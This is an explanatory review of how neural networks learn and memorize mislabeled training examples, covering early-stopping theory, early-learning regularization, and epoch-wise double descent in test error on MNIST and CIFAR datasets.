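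Networks do not always fit clean examples before mislabeled ones, even when the label noise is random. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) finds the reverse order in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and also on MNIST, when every step uses the whole training set instead of a small batch. The paper's explanation is that a mislabeled example can receive a larger push than a clean one from the beginning. But full-batch training alone cannot be enough to reverse the order, because the theorem of Liu and colleagues also assumes it. How much the clean examples have in common at the start of training probably matters too.

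### Clustered data and distance from the starting weights

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, a year before Liu and colleagues' work, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved that a network with one hidden layer can recover the true labels if training stops early enough. They assume that the inputs form *K* tight clusters of similar size and that all the examples in a cluster belong to the same class, though a class may consist of several clusters. The network outputs a single number, each class corresponds to a value between −1 and 1, and training minimizes the squared difference between output and label.

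Under these assumptions, if the hidden layer is wide enough and few enough labels are wrong, then after at most on the order of *K* steps, the network's output for every input near a cluster center is closest to the value of its true class. This is true even for the mislabeled training examples. The required width is on the order of *K*² to *K*⁴ units, so it depends on the number of clusters and not on the number of training examples.

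The theorem allows at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster to be wrong, where δ is the smallest gap between the values of two classes. With two classes at −1 and 1, the gap is 2 and the limit is 25%. With ten evenly spaced classes, the gap is 2/9 and the limit is below 3%, much less than networks tolerate in experiments. The limit is low largely because the network uses one output for all classes. A wrong label can differ from the true one by as much as 2, so even a few can move a cluster's average label closer to the value of another class. A classifier with a separate output for each class does not have this problem. Within the limit, the wrong labels in a cluster can be chosen in any way, not just at random.

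The proof splits what the network still has to learn into two parts:

given labels − outputs = (true labels − outputs) + (given labels − true labels)

Li and colleagues call the first term on the right the clean residual. The second term is the label noise. How fast the network fits each one depends on the *Jacobian*, a table of how much a small change in each weight changes the output for each training example. Examples in the same cluster have nearly identical rows in this table, so a small change in the weights can easily move the outputs of a whole cluster together but can barely move one example's output away from its neighbors' outputs. Removing the clean residual requires moving whole clusters, which gradient descent does in a few steps. Fitting most of the label noise requires separating neighbors, which takes far longer.

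The strength of each such joint movement is a *singular value* of the Jacobian, and the network learns along it at a speed roughly proportional to the square of that value. Li and colleagues computed the singular values for a network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 airplane and automobile images from CIFAR-10. Only 10 to 20 exceeded a tenth of the largest one. If the Jacobian stays about the same during training, the network learns everything outside those 10 to 20 directions at most a hundredth as fast as the easiest one. The distribution of singular values looked much the same before and after training. The measurement supports the assumption that real images have this structure, at least for two classes that are fairly easy to tell apart.

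A second theorem concerns how far the weights must move to fit a wrong label. Suppose that two inputs are a distance ε apart but their labels differ by δ because one label is wrong. To fit both, the network's output must change by δ over a distance of ε, and a function that steep requires weights at least about δ/ε away from their random starting values. The early-stopped network's weights stay within a distance on the order of √*K* of those values. The first theorem requires clusters so tight that δ/ε is at least on the order of *K*². When there are many clusters, fitting even one wrong label therefore requires moving the weights much farther than learning all the true labels does.

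The experiments agree with this explanation. On 3,000 MNIST digits, the weights ended farther from their starting values when more of the labels were wrong. In a larger run, with 50,000 digits and 4.8 million weights, Li and colleagues assigned random classes to up to half of the digits. When they stopped training early, the network's predictions on the training digits matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time. After 200 epochs, it had instead fitted nearly all of the given labels, and accuracy on test digits had dropped. They also generated data to match the theory, with 400 points in two clusters and about 15% of the labels wrong. Within the first few steps, the network classified the points well. At step 80, the losses of clean and mislabeled points were still clearly separated, but by step 4,500 they overlapped because the network had fitted both.

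These results justify early stopping as a way to limit how far the weights move from their starting values. Li and colleagues suggest penalizing that distance directly, whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes distance from zero. Neither approach gives a usable stopping time for real data, because the constants in the theorem are unknown. The theorem also assumes balanced clusters, so it does not cover rare clean images, which have few or no close neighbors.

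### Early-learning regularization as a test of the mechanism

If memorization follows from the shift in residuals, a change that reverses the shift should prevent it. Liu and colleagues designed *early-learning regularization* to do this. Other methods discard or relabel suspicious examples. This one keeps every example and every given label, and adds a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/*n*) Σᵢ log(1 − **p**ᵢ · **t**ᵢ)

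Here the target **t**ᵢ is a running average of the network's past predictions for example *i*, and λ sets the strength of the term. The dot product **p** · **t** multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds the results. It is close to 1 when the current prediction and the average are both confident and agree. The logarithm then becomes very negative, so training can lower the loss by keeping the network's predictions consistent with its earlier ones.

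Each time an example comes up, the target changes according to

**t** ← β**t** + (1 − β)**p**

All targets start at zero, so the new term has no effect at first and gains strength over the first few passes. With β = 0.7, the value Liu and colleagues chose for evenly spread noise on CIFAR-10, the targets built from past predictions reach 30% of their full size after one pass and 83% after five. By then, the network has ideally learned the true classes and memorized few of the wrong labels.

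The effect on the gradient is to replace **p** − **y** with **p** − **y** + λ**g**, where the entry of **g** for class *c* is

g_c = p_c (**p** · **t** − t_c) / (1 − **p** · **t**)

This entry is negative for the class that dominates the target, which is normally the true class. In the example with 100 dog photographs, progress stopped when the probability of "dog" reached 0.7. Suppose the target for "dog" is also 0.7. Then **p** · **t** is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the entry of **g** for "dog" is 0.7 × (0.58 − 0.7)/0.42 = −0.2. With λ = 3, again the value chosen for CIFAR-10, this adds 0.6 to the upward pull of every photograph. The upward pull of a clean photograph grows from 0.3 to 0.9, and the downward pull of a mislabeled one shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1. The totals change from 21 against 21 to 63 upward against 3 downward, so the network goes on learning that these photographs show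 dogs. At a probability and target of 0.9, even the mislabeled photographs raise the probability of "dog".

In the CIFAR-10 run with 40% of the labels flipped, this prevented memorization, and the network ended with high accuracy on both clean and mislabeled images. Test accuracy with a ResNet-34 improved at every noise level. CIFAR-100 in the table below is a similar collection with 100 classes. "Class-dependent" means that mislabeled images from each affected class tend to receive a particular wrong label.

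| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy alone | With early-learning regularization |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% evenly spread | 86.98% | 91.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% evenly spread | 81.88% | 89.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% evenly spread | 74.14% | 86.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% evenly spread | 53.82% | 73.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 80.11% | 90.12% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% evenly spread | 48.20% | 68.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.74% | 73.26% |

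Liu and colleagues took the cross-entropy figures from an earlier paper that used the same architecture. They did not compare their method with plain early stopping, so it is unclear how much of the gain could come from just ending training sooner. They also built a stronger version of their method that adds a second network, a running average of the weights, and training on blends of two images. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, this version reached 88.62% accuracy, compared with 72.54% without the additions. The plain version is the better test of the mechanism, because the additions could help for unrelated reasons.

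Liu and colleagues also tested variants of their method that failed. When they kept the running average but removed the new term from the loss, the averages came to reproduce the wrong labels. When they kept the term but used the latest prediction, not an average, as the target, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise fell to 38%. They also tried a more familiar penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the target. A weak penalty did not prevent memorization, while a strong one delayed it but made the network overfit its early predictions, including the mistakes, before it memorized the wrong labels.

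This last failure comes from the gradient of the divergence penalty, λ(**p** − **t**), which is zero whenever the prediction and target agree. In the dog example, with both at 0.7, the penalty would leave the pulls at 21 against 21. Because the target is an average of earlier predictions, it lags behind the current one. When the network becomes more confident in the true class, the penalty therefore pulls it back. The added term has to keep pushing toward the class the network gave the highest probability early on, even after the prediction has caught up with the target.

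Together, these trials are good evidence that the residuals cause memorization, because changing the residuals while holding the data and architecture fixed changes whether the network memorizes.

However, how well the method works depends on how accurate the early predictions are. Suppose the network gives a correctly labeled truck a 70% probability of being an automobile, and the running average gives the same probability. With only two classes, the arithmetic is the same as for a mislabeled dog, and the new term cancels most of the pull toward the correct label.

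Wrong labels that the network learns early cause a similar problem, because they enter the running average along with the correct ones. This may be one reason why the gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text. An estimated 38.5% of these labels are wrong, and labels derived from text are likely to be wrong in recurring ways, which makes the errors easier to learn early. Test accuracy on Clothing1M rose from 69.10% to 72.87%, about half the gain on CIFAR-10 with 40% evenly spread noise. The comparison is loose, since the Clothing1M network had already been trained on ImageNet and was then trained for only ten epochs.

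## The mid-training rise in test error on CIFAR-10, and how much noise it takes

In the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, test accuracy dropped as the network memorized wrong labels and was still low when training ended after 200 epochs. On harder images, a large network can recover some or all of the lost accuracy if training continues much longer. Nakkiran and colleagues published the first systematic study of this pattern in deep networks, in which test error rises and then falls a second time. Their results conflicted with the common view that a network first learns and then overfits, and that further training only makes the overfitting worse.

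### The 2019 experiments

Their main network was a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They varied its width *k*, the number of filters in its first group of layers (later groups have 2*k*, 4*k* and 8*k*). The standard network has *k* = 64. They trained it with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 for 4,000 epochs, whereas an ordinary run takes a few hundred at most. They trained their other image network, which had five layers, with stochastic gradient descent for 500,000 steps, or about 1,280 epochs. Most runs augmented the data with random crops and mirror images of the training photographs. Each altered copy kept the original's given label, even if it was wrong.

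| Network and dataset | Hump at 0% noise | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | no | yes | yes |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | no | yes | yes |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10, with augmentation | no | yes | yes |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10, without augmentation | no | yes | yes |

With 15% label noise, ResNet18's test error on CIFAR-10 also rose and then fell again during training, and more noise made this hump higher. With 10% noise, test error could be lower at the end of training than at its first minimum, so Nakkiran and colleagues advise that stopping when test error starts to increase is not always the best strategy.

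They plotted the humps but did not tabulate their heights and epochs. A blog post, *Reproducing deep double descent*, gives approximate epochs. Its writer, a programmer new to machine learning, reran the ResNet18 experiment at seven widths and at 0%, 10% and 20% noise. Without added noise, there was no hump. At 10%, the test error of the wider networks rose around epochs 100 to 300 and later fell below its first minimum. At 20%, the rise was more pronounced, and the test error of the wider networks did not return to its first minimum during the run.

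At 20% noise, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 with Adam, plain stochastic gradient descent, and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, using three learning-rate schedules for each, and found a hump in test error every time. Whether the hump appears depends on the size of the network. In networks too small to ever fit the given labels, test error fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the labels by the end, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. Only larger networks had test error that fell a second time.

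### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that test error peaks when a training procedure can only just fit its training set. They define the *effective model complexity* of a procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit:

effective model complexity = max { *n* : average training error on *n* examples ≤ ε }

The average is over training sets of *n* examples from the same source, including wrong labels, and ε is a small tolerance, set to 0.1. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training, so the same network has a higher complexity after more steps. Rademacher complexity, by contrast, depends only on the architecture and the set of images, not on the length of training or the true labels, so it can't explain a peak that appears partway through a run.

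Their hypothesis compares this complexity with the actual number of training examples. When the complexity is well below or well above that number, any change that raises it should lower test error. When the two are about equal, such a change may lower test error or raise it. Suppose a network could fit only 5,000 noisy images after a short run, 50,000 after a longer one and 200,000 after a very long one. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would pass through all three conditions as training continued, and a hump in test error could appear in the middle.

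Nakkiran and colleagues explain the middle case with an intuition that theorists have justified only for linear models. A model that can barely fit the training set has effectively only one way to do so, and making it fit wrong labels as well disrupts its predictions everywhere. A model with spare capacity can fit the same labels in many ways, and training seems to find one that does less harm.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is a pair of maps in their post about the work, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019). The maps show training error and test error for networks of many widths at every stage of training, with 15% label noise. The line where networks first interpolate on the training-error map matches the ridge of highest error on the test-error map. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) found a similar link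 between network size and the mid-training rise in test error on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Their convolutional networks could reach zero training error from a width of 15 upward, and the rise appeared only in networks past that width.

The match is looser than "near interpolation" suggests. With a tolerance of 0.1, a run crosses the threshold at 90% training accuracy. If the network has fitted all the clean examples by then, the bookkeeping identity gives a memorized fraction of 50% at a noise rate of 20%, 33% at 15%, and zero at 10%. At noise rates of 10% or less, a network could cross the threshold without memorizing any wrong labels, so marking interpolation would require a smaller tolerance. Gamba and colleagues also found that with data augmentation, test error peaked at widths too small to fit the training set. They see the same mismatch in earlier work, including the 2019 experiments,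 and suspect that the tested widths are too far apart.

### Damage to nearby images

To memorize a photograph of a dog labeled "cat", the network has to change weights that it also uses for other photographs. It can then misclassify an unseen dog with a similar pose or background as a cat, even though it classified that dog correctly before.

How far this effect reaches depends on the shape of the function around the memorized photograph. The 2019 post illustrates the harmless case with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every noisy data point but otherwise stays close to the true curve, so each wrong value affects only a narrow spike. Gamba and colleagues tested whether image networks behave this way by removing more and more fine detail from each training image and checking whether the network still predicted the given label. Wide networks kept predicting the wrong label over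 a large region around each mislabeled image. Networks that could only just interpolate fitted the images much less smoothly, so small changes to an image raised the loss sharply, especially around mislabeled images but also around clean ones.

These altered images were still close copies of the training images, so the test gives little evidence of how many new photographs fall into the affected regions. A second experiment used real test images. Gamba and colleagues chose 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, changed 80% of the labels in each, and trained networks of increasing width. As width increased, test error on the untouched classes fell, rose and fell again, but this pattern disappeared on the corrupted classes. This fits the idea that a wide network does better near clean images and stays wrong near mislabeled ones. But the case is extreme, because wrong labels outnumbered correct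 ones in the corrupted classes, and the network could have learned a rule that produces some of them.

If the damage is local, networks trained with different wrong labels should make different mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNet18s at each width, each with its own random set of 15% wrong labels, and combined their predictions by vote. Voting reduced test error most for networks just wide enough to fit the training set. Voting cannot remove a mistake that all five networks share, so the extra mistakes at those widths must differ between networks. The five also had different starting weights, so the wrong labels may not account for all of the difference.

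### Timing of the rise and the memorized fraction

The rise in test error begins at the start of the memorization phase or slightly earlier. In the MNIST runs, test accuracy peaked around epoch 5, and training accuracy at that epoch was still close to one minus the noise rate.

Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, observed that when the training data contain many wrong labels, test accuracy dips while the network memorizes those labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* adds a measurement that doesn't rely on predictions, an estimate of how many independent directions the gradients of individual training examples spread over. This number grows during memorization and shrinks once the network has fitted the wrong labels. In several settings, it began to grow before test accuracy visibly dropped. At its peak, between 69% and 96% of the 100 examples that contributed most to it were mislabeled,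 depending on the network and dataset.

Even if test error rises while a network is memorizing mislabeled examples, the rise could have another cause, such as the learning rate. Runs that differ only in label noise are better evidence. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the hump in test error disappeared when they removed the label noise. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) started from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and likewise found a hump on CIFAR-10 with added noise but none without it.

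Chou and colleagues also looked for where in the network the damage occurred. At many points in training, they fitted a new linear classifier to the features that the network's last layer receives. On clean labels, this classifier was more accurate than the network itself, on both training and test images. So the features still contained information about the true classes that the last layer had stopped using well. But the features were damaged too, since the new classifier's accuracy stopped improving while test accuracy fell, and by another measure the classes became harder to separate.

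The second fall does not simply undo the damage. Stern and colleagues split the change in test accuracy between an epoch *e* and the end of training into two parts:

final accuracy = accuracy at epoch *e* + newly learned share − forgotten share

The forgotten share consists of test images that the network classified correctly at epoch *e* but misclassifies at the end. In their noisy runs, the network forgot a large share of the test images during the dip and never relearned many of them. Most of the later gain came from images it had been getting wrong before. Two models from one run can therefore have the same test error but misclassify different images. If a network is right on 8,500 of 10,000 test images at its first peak and again at the end, it may have forgotten 500 of those images and learned 500 others.

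### Noise from 0% to 10%

The 2019 experiments tested no noise rates between 0%, where no run had a hump, and 10%, where every run in the table had one. Stephenson and Lee tested rates in that range using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, trained with stochastic gradient descent at widths of 4, 32, 64 and 92. They averaged ten runs for each combination of width and noise rate, each with its own starting weights and selection of relabeled images. They avoided CIFAR-100 because its labels contain many more errors and ambiguous cases, which would obscure the effect of a small amount of added noise.

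| Noise rate | Width 4 or 32 | Width 64 (standard) | Width 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | error falls throughout | error falls throughout | error falls throughout |
| 2.5% | little or no hump | very small hump, end is best | very small hump, end is best |
| 5% | little or no hump | hump, end is best | hump, end is best |
| 7.5% | little or no hump | hump | hump, end is best |
| 10% | little or no hump | hump, first minimum is best | hump, first minimum is best |

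No network had a visible hump below 2.5% noise. At 2.5%, the hump was about as large as the random jitter of test error between epochs, so a more precise measurement might find a smaller hump at lower noise. For the standard-width network, Stephenson and Lee report that test error is lowest at the end of training when noise is between 2.5% and 5%, so stopping at the first minimum becomes better somewhere between 5% and 10%. For the wider network, this change happened at a higher noise level.

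If Stephenson and Lee drew their random labels from all ten classes, a stated rate of 2.5% means that only 2.25% of the labels were wrong.

### A patience rule at each noise rate

The usual early-stopping rule, with a patience of *P*, stops training after *P* epochs without improvement and keeps the model from the best epoch. If the error reaches its first minimum at epoch *a* and next falls below that minimum at epoch *b*, training reaches epoch *b* only if *P* is at least *b* − *a*.

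Below 2.5% label noise, test error does not rise mid-training. The stopping rule ends training once the error is improving more slowly than it fluctuates, and it keeps a slightly worse model than a full run would produce.

Between 2.5% and 5% noise at the standard width, the rule stops on the hump and returns the model from the first minimum, though the model at the end of the run would have been better. At 2.5%, the hump is so small that the rule may get past it by luck. At 5%, a typical patience is too short. *Reproducing deep double descent* reran the experiment with Adam and 10% noise, and the hump lasted about 200 epochs. A patience of 10 or 20 epochs would have ended that run long before the recovery.

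At 10% noise in the sweep, the same rule correctly selects the model at the first minimum, since no later epoch does better. It also avoids the remaining training.

Someone who doesn't know the noise rate can avoid the problem by training to the end, saving the model at regular intervals, and choosing the version with the lowest held-out error. This takes extra computing time but keeps both minima available. Stern and colleagues average the class probabilities of the final network with those of selected earlier versions, because the earlier versions correctly classify some images that the final one misclassifies. This improved on the best single version both with and without label noise.

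A stopping epoch tuned on a small network would probably be too late for a large one. *On Optimal Early Stopping* (2022) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found that the best time to stop came earlier as the networks became wider, at both 10% and 30% noise. With 20% noise, it also came earlier as they became deeper.

### Different thresholds with different training recipes

For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, results differ on whether to stop early. Stephenson and Lee found that test error was lower at the first minimum than at the end of training, while Nakkiran and colleagues and *Reproducing deep double descent* found that large networks could do better at the end.

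The most obvious difference is the optimizer, which was stochastic gradient descent in the sweep and Adam in the other two. Stephenson and Lee took their settings from the 2019 paper for easier comparison, but found them suboptimal and chose others for later experiments. The networks may have differed too. The sweep used the ResNet18 from the TorchVision software library. *Reproducing deep double descent* tried that version first and found that it shrinks its input too much for CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide. Stephenson and Lee may have adapted it, but if they didn't, their network preserved much less detail. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which one moves the threshold.

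The thresholds of 2.5%, 5% and 10% therefore describe one architecture, one dataset and one training recipe. Recent work has not replaced them with better ones. Chou and colleagues used 0%, 10% and 20% noise, which is too coarse to test a threshold of 2.5%. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) associates epoch-wise double descent with low noise rates, where the second peak in accuracy is higher than the first, and uses CIFAR-100 with 10% noise as its typical case. That agrees with the sweep about low noise, but it counts 10% as low and the sweep does not. On the theoretical side, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of the hump and of late overfitting give no exact criterion for when fitting the remaining noise stops doing harm.

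Chou and colleagues regard the hump as a product of non-standard training, since researchers usually have to add wrong labels to get one. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but noise rates of 8% or more are common in data collected from the web or from crowd workers. The length of the training runs is more unusual than the noise. Someone who trains for 50 epochs may see test error start to rise, but will probably stop before it has come back down.

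### The objection to effective model complexity

Stephenson and Lee use the sweep to argue against the complexity hypothesis. The hypothesis sets no minimum noise rate for the hump, so they reason that if it were true, every network that eventually fits its training set would show one. Their wide networks showed none at noise rates below 2.5%.

A run without a hump doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which allows test error to move in either direction while the network is close to interpolation. Nakkiran and colleagues reported a flat stretch instead of a peak when they compared networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 without added noise. They also consider label noise a stand-in for anything that makes the data hard for the model to represent. But because the hypothesis permits both outcomes, it cannot predict how much noise it takes to produce a hump, or whether the second minimum will be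 lower than the first.

The MNIST runs show the same vagueness in the hypothesis. At 80% noise, test accuracy peaked around epoch 3, when the network's predictions still differed from roughly 80% of the given labels. By epoch 23 it had memorized half of the wrong labels, so training error was still at least 40%, which is not close to interpolation. Test accuracy had already been falling for most of that time. The hypothesis fits these results only if the critical range is very wide, and Nakkiran and colleagues say they do not fully understand what determines its width.

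The stronger objection is that changing the training procedure can remove the hump. Stephenson and Lee did this at noise rates up to 40% by replacing the last layer's weights with an estimate of their fully trained values. They call this, strictly speaking, a counterexample. Taken literally, the hypothesis survives, because it never requires error to rise. But the result casts serious doubt on it as an explanation of the hump, since two procedures can both pass the point of interpolation and only one of them has a hump. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) reports that a simpler change, using a smaller step size for the final, fully connected layer, was enough to eliminate the hump in a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random noise.

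## Why test error can fall again after wrong labels are memorized

A network keeps its memorized wrong labels when test error falls again, so forgetting them cannot explain the improvement on new images. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) looked for the cause by tracking clean and mislabeled images separately through very long training runs.

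### Three networks that fitted the same wrong labels

Kubo and colleagues trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after giving about 30% of the training images random incorrect labels. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in the 2019 ResNet18 runs. This low rate partly explains the large epoch counts.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Epochs trained | Fits only clean images until | Test loss after that |
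|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.4 million | 100,000 | epoch 100 | rises until about epoch 7,000, then falls |
| 4 | 9.2 million | 1,000,000 | epoch 100 | levels off |
| 2 | 3.7 million | 1,000,000 | epoch 300 | rises and stays up |

By the end, all three networks had fitted both the clean and the mislabeled images about equally well. Only the largest had a second fall, so fitting the wrong labels is not enough to cause one. A perfect fit is not necessary either, because the largest network's test loss began to fall again while its training loss could still go lower. The loss on mislabeled images dropped only slightly after that. Theorists call the final state *benign overfitting*, meaning that the network fits its wrong labels but still does well on new data.

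Kubo and colleagues use test loss to determine when these phases occur, but test loss can fall simply because a network becomes less overconfident. They show accuracy only as curves, so it is hard to say how many more test images the largest network got right. The three networks also differ in both depth and width, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters. The smaller networks trained ten times as long, though, so a lack of training time probably doesn't explain why they showed no second fall.

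### Clean and mislabeled images inside the network

To fit both kinds of label, a network has to give different outputs for similar images, such as two frogs of which one has the label "truck". Kubo and colleagues measured where in the network the two kinds of image part ways. For each class and each hidden layer, they averaged the layer's activations (the outputs of its units) over the correctly labeled frogs, and again over the mislabeled frogs. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages **a** and **b**:

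similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 if the averages point in the same direction, and it decreases as the angle between them grows. It can't be negative because these units never output a negative number. Kubo and colleagues averaged the result over the ten classes.

The similarity fell during training in all three networks, most of all in the layers closest to the output. It began to fall around epoch 1,000 in the two larger networks and around epoch 30,000 in the smallest, in each case when the loss on mislabeled images started to drop steeply. In the largest network, this was thousands of epochs before test loss began to fall again.

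Kubo and colleagues conclude that test error falls a second time only if the network separates the two kinds of image well enough, because the smallest network separated them much less. But separation alone can't be sufficient, because the middle network separated them about as much as the largest and its test error didn't fall again.

Separation may also be little more than another sign of memorization. The mislabeled frogs have nine different wrong labels. To fit those labels, a network's last hidden layer must place some of these frogs with the trucks and others with the cats, which moves their average away from that of the correctly labeled frogs. A second result calls for the same caution. In the two larger networks, correctly classified test images had activations much like those of clean training images, while misclassified test images had activations like those of mislabeled training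 images. But a test frog misclassified as a truck probably has activations like a truck's in the later layers, whatever caused the error.

Around epoch 7,000, at about the time of the second fall in test error, a single unit in the second hidden layer of the largest network began to produce far larger outputs than the rest, eventually more than ten times their typical size. The size of its outputs depended on the image's true class, not its given label. Kubo and colleagues propose that this unit compresses the general pattern of the images into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest free to memorize wrong labels. Similar units appeared in the smaller networks, but only shortly before the millionth epoch, so a second fall may not have had time to follow. The proposal is based on this coincidence in timing, and switching the unit off and measuring test accuracy would test it more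 directly.

### Clean examples that the network learns late

A simpler explanation is that the network hasn't finished learning from its clean examples when it starts to memorize the wrong labels. Memorization then raises test error in the middle of the run, and further learning from the clean examples lowers it afterward.

Stern and colleagues found support for this by counting the clean and mislabeled training images that had a large loss at each epoch of the second rise in test accuracy. Most of these images were clean, and the researchers conclude that most of what the network memorizes at this stage is correctly labeled. In their account, the network learns general but difficult patterns from the clean images while it learns irrelevant features of the mislabeled ones.

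Clean images usually outnumber mislabeled ones in the whole training set, so a clean majority alone would be weak evidence. Counting only images with a large loss makes the evidence stronger, because the easy clean images already have a small loss by then. The count still doesn't show that these late-learned images cause the improvement on the test set.

Stephenson and Lee split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The largest components describe broad areas of light and color, and the smaller ones add finer detail. They reasoned that networks learn the smaller components more slowly, so they deleted these from the training images and left the test images unchanged. As they deleted more components, the fall, rise and second fall in test error became less pronounced. This sequence disappeared when only the 100 largest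 components remained, although these account for 90% of the variance and ResNet18 could still fit the training set.

Test accuracy also dropped, so the deleted detail was informative, as we would expect if late learning of fine detail produces the second fall in test error. But the deletion also made the training images blurrier than the test images, and this mismatch could have changed the curve in other ways.

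### A linear model with a second fall

Stephenson and Lee also built an exactly solvable model that predicts a weighted sum of its inputs and is trained to minimize squared error. The training inputs vary more along some directions than others. If *x* is the variance along a direction and γ is the step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies the part still to be learned along it by 1 − γ*x*. After *t* steps, a fraction *r* = (1 − γ*x*)ᵗ remains, so the model learns high-variance directions first.

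Rearranged, and leaving out a constant factor, their formula for how much one direction adds to the expected test loss is

*r*² + (σ/*x*)(1 − *r*)²

The first term is the signal that the model has yet to learn, which shrinks during training, while the second is the label noise that the model has fitted, which grows. The strength of the noise is σ, which Stephenson and Lee set to zero in all directions except those with above-average variance.

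Two directions are enough to produce a second fall. Suppose that one is fast and noisy, and the other is slow and free of noise. Write *a* for σ/*x* in the fast direction. Its contribution starts at 1, falls to *a*/(1 + *a*), and then rises to *a*. The slow direction contributes 1 until the model gets to it, and then falls to 0. If the slow direction hardly changes before the fast one is finished, the total test loss is:

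| Noise *a* | Start | First minimum | Top of the hump | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2 |

With *a* = 0.2, the rise is only 0.03. If the model learns the slow direction at a twentieth of the speed of the fast one, steady improvement in the slow direction hides the rise, and test loss falls throughout. With *a* = 1, test loss visibly rises, then falls below its first minimum. With *a* = 2, it ends above its first minimum. The switch from ending below to ending above happens at about *a* = 1.6. Stephenson and Lee saw the same progression on CIFAR-10 as they raised the noise rate from 0% to 10%.

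Their full model has many directions with a realistic spread of variances. It produces a hump in test error only when the number of inputs is close to the number of training examples. It also predicts no hump for very large networks. They did not observe this in ResNet18, perhaps because their networks were still too small.

Kubo and colleagues argue that differences in learning speed cannot explain why a network does well on new data after fitting its wrong labels perfectly. This objection does not hold for the linear model. With at least as many inputs as examples, the model eventually fits every given label exactly, but its test loss can still fall late in training because the last directions it learns contain signal and no noise.

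### Noise learned first or last

That assumption about the noise is hard to reconcile with the experiments. In the linear model, the noise is in the directions that the model learns first, but networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 memorized random wrong labels after learning most of the clean examples.

Stephenson and Lee need the assumption because their model has no hump at any noise level or size if the noise affects all directions equally. The noise term is σ/*x*, so for the same amount of noise it is 20 times as large in a direction with a twentieth of the variance. The slow directions would then raise test loss at the end of training instead of lowering it.

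The model needs label noise that mainly affects the directions learned early, and random label noise does not seem to do that. In the measurement by Li and colleagues on 10,000 airplane and automobile images, only 10 to 20 directions were learned fast. Label errors spread evenly over 10,000 directions would put 0.1% to 0.2% of their total squared size into those. Stephenson and Lee argue informally that random relabeling does not affect all directions equally, but this does not show that it mainly affects the early ones. They also note that the noise in their model is correlated across examples, which makes it more like systematic noise than like labels drawn by chance.

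The two accounts are compatible if learning wrong labels "first" means only learning them before the last clean information. If the example had a third direction, free of noise and learned even faster than the other two, test loss would start one unit higher and lose that unit at the very beginning, and the rest of the curve would stay the same. The network would then learn easy clean patterns, wrong labels, and difficult clean patterns, in that order. Real networks plausibly follow this order, since *Fisher Rank Inflation* found that some wrong labels were already fitted while the hardest clean examples still had a high loss.

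So the claim that networks learn noise last is too strong, and the linear model is too simple at the start of training. The model also requires the slowest informative directions to stay nearly free of noise, which nobody has justified for random noise.

### Whether the network isolates its wrong labels

Test error may also fall again because the network changes how it memorizes wrong labels. It might first memorize a mislabeled frog image in a way that distorts its predictions for many other frog images, and later store the exception without distorting the others.

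*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* tests this idea with nearest neighbors. For each mislabeled training image, it finds the clean training images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer and checks whether most of them belong to the image's true class. If they do, the mislabeled image still lies among correctly labeled images of its true class, and the wrong label affects only a small area around it. The experiments compare fully trained networks of different widths, not different epochs of one run.

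| Network and dataset | Mislabeled images whose neighbors show the true class, in the widest networks |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4,000 MNIST digits | nearly 100% |
| Five-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | about 60% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0% |

In the first two cases, this share rose again along with test accuracy once the networks were wide enough to fit all the labels. In ResNet18, it dropped to zero at that width and stayed there, although test error still fell a second time as width increased. The mislabeled frogs were now closest to the trucks or cats that their labels named. The paper acknowledges that this contradicts its hypothesis. It suggests that cosine similarity may capture complex features poorly, which could explain the lower share for the convolutional network. That would not explain a share of zero, because ResNet18's neighbors consistently matched the wrong label.

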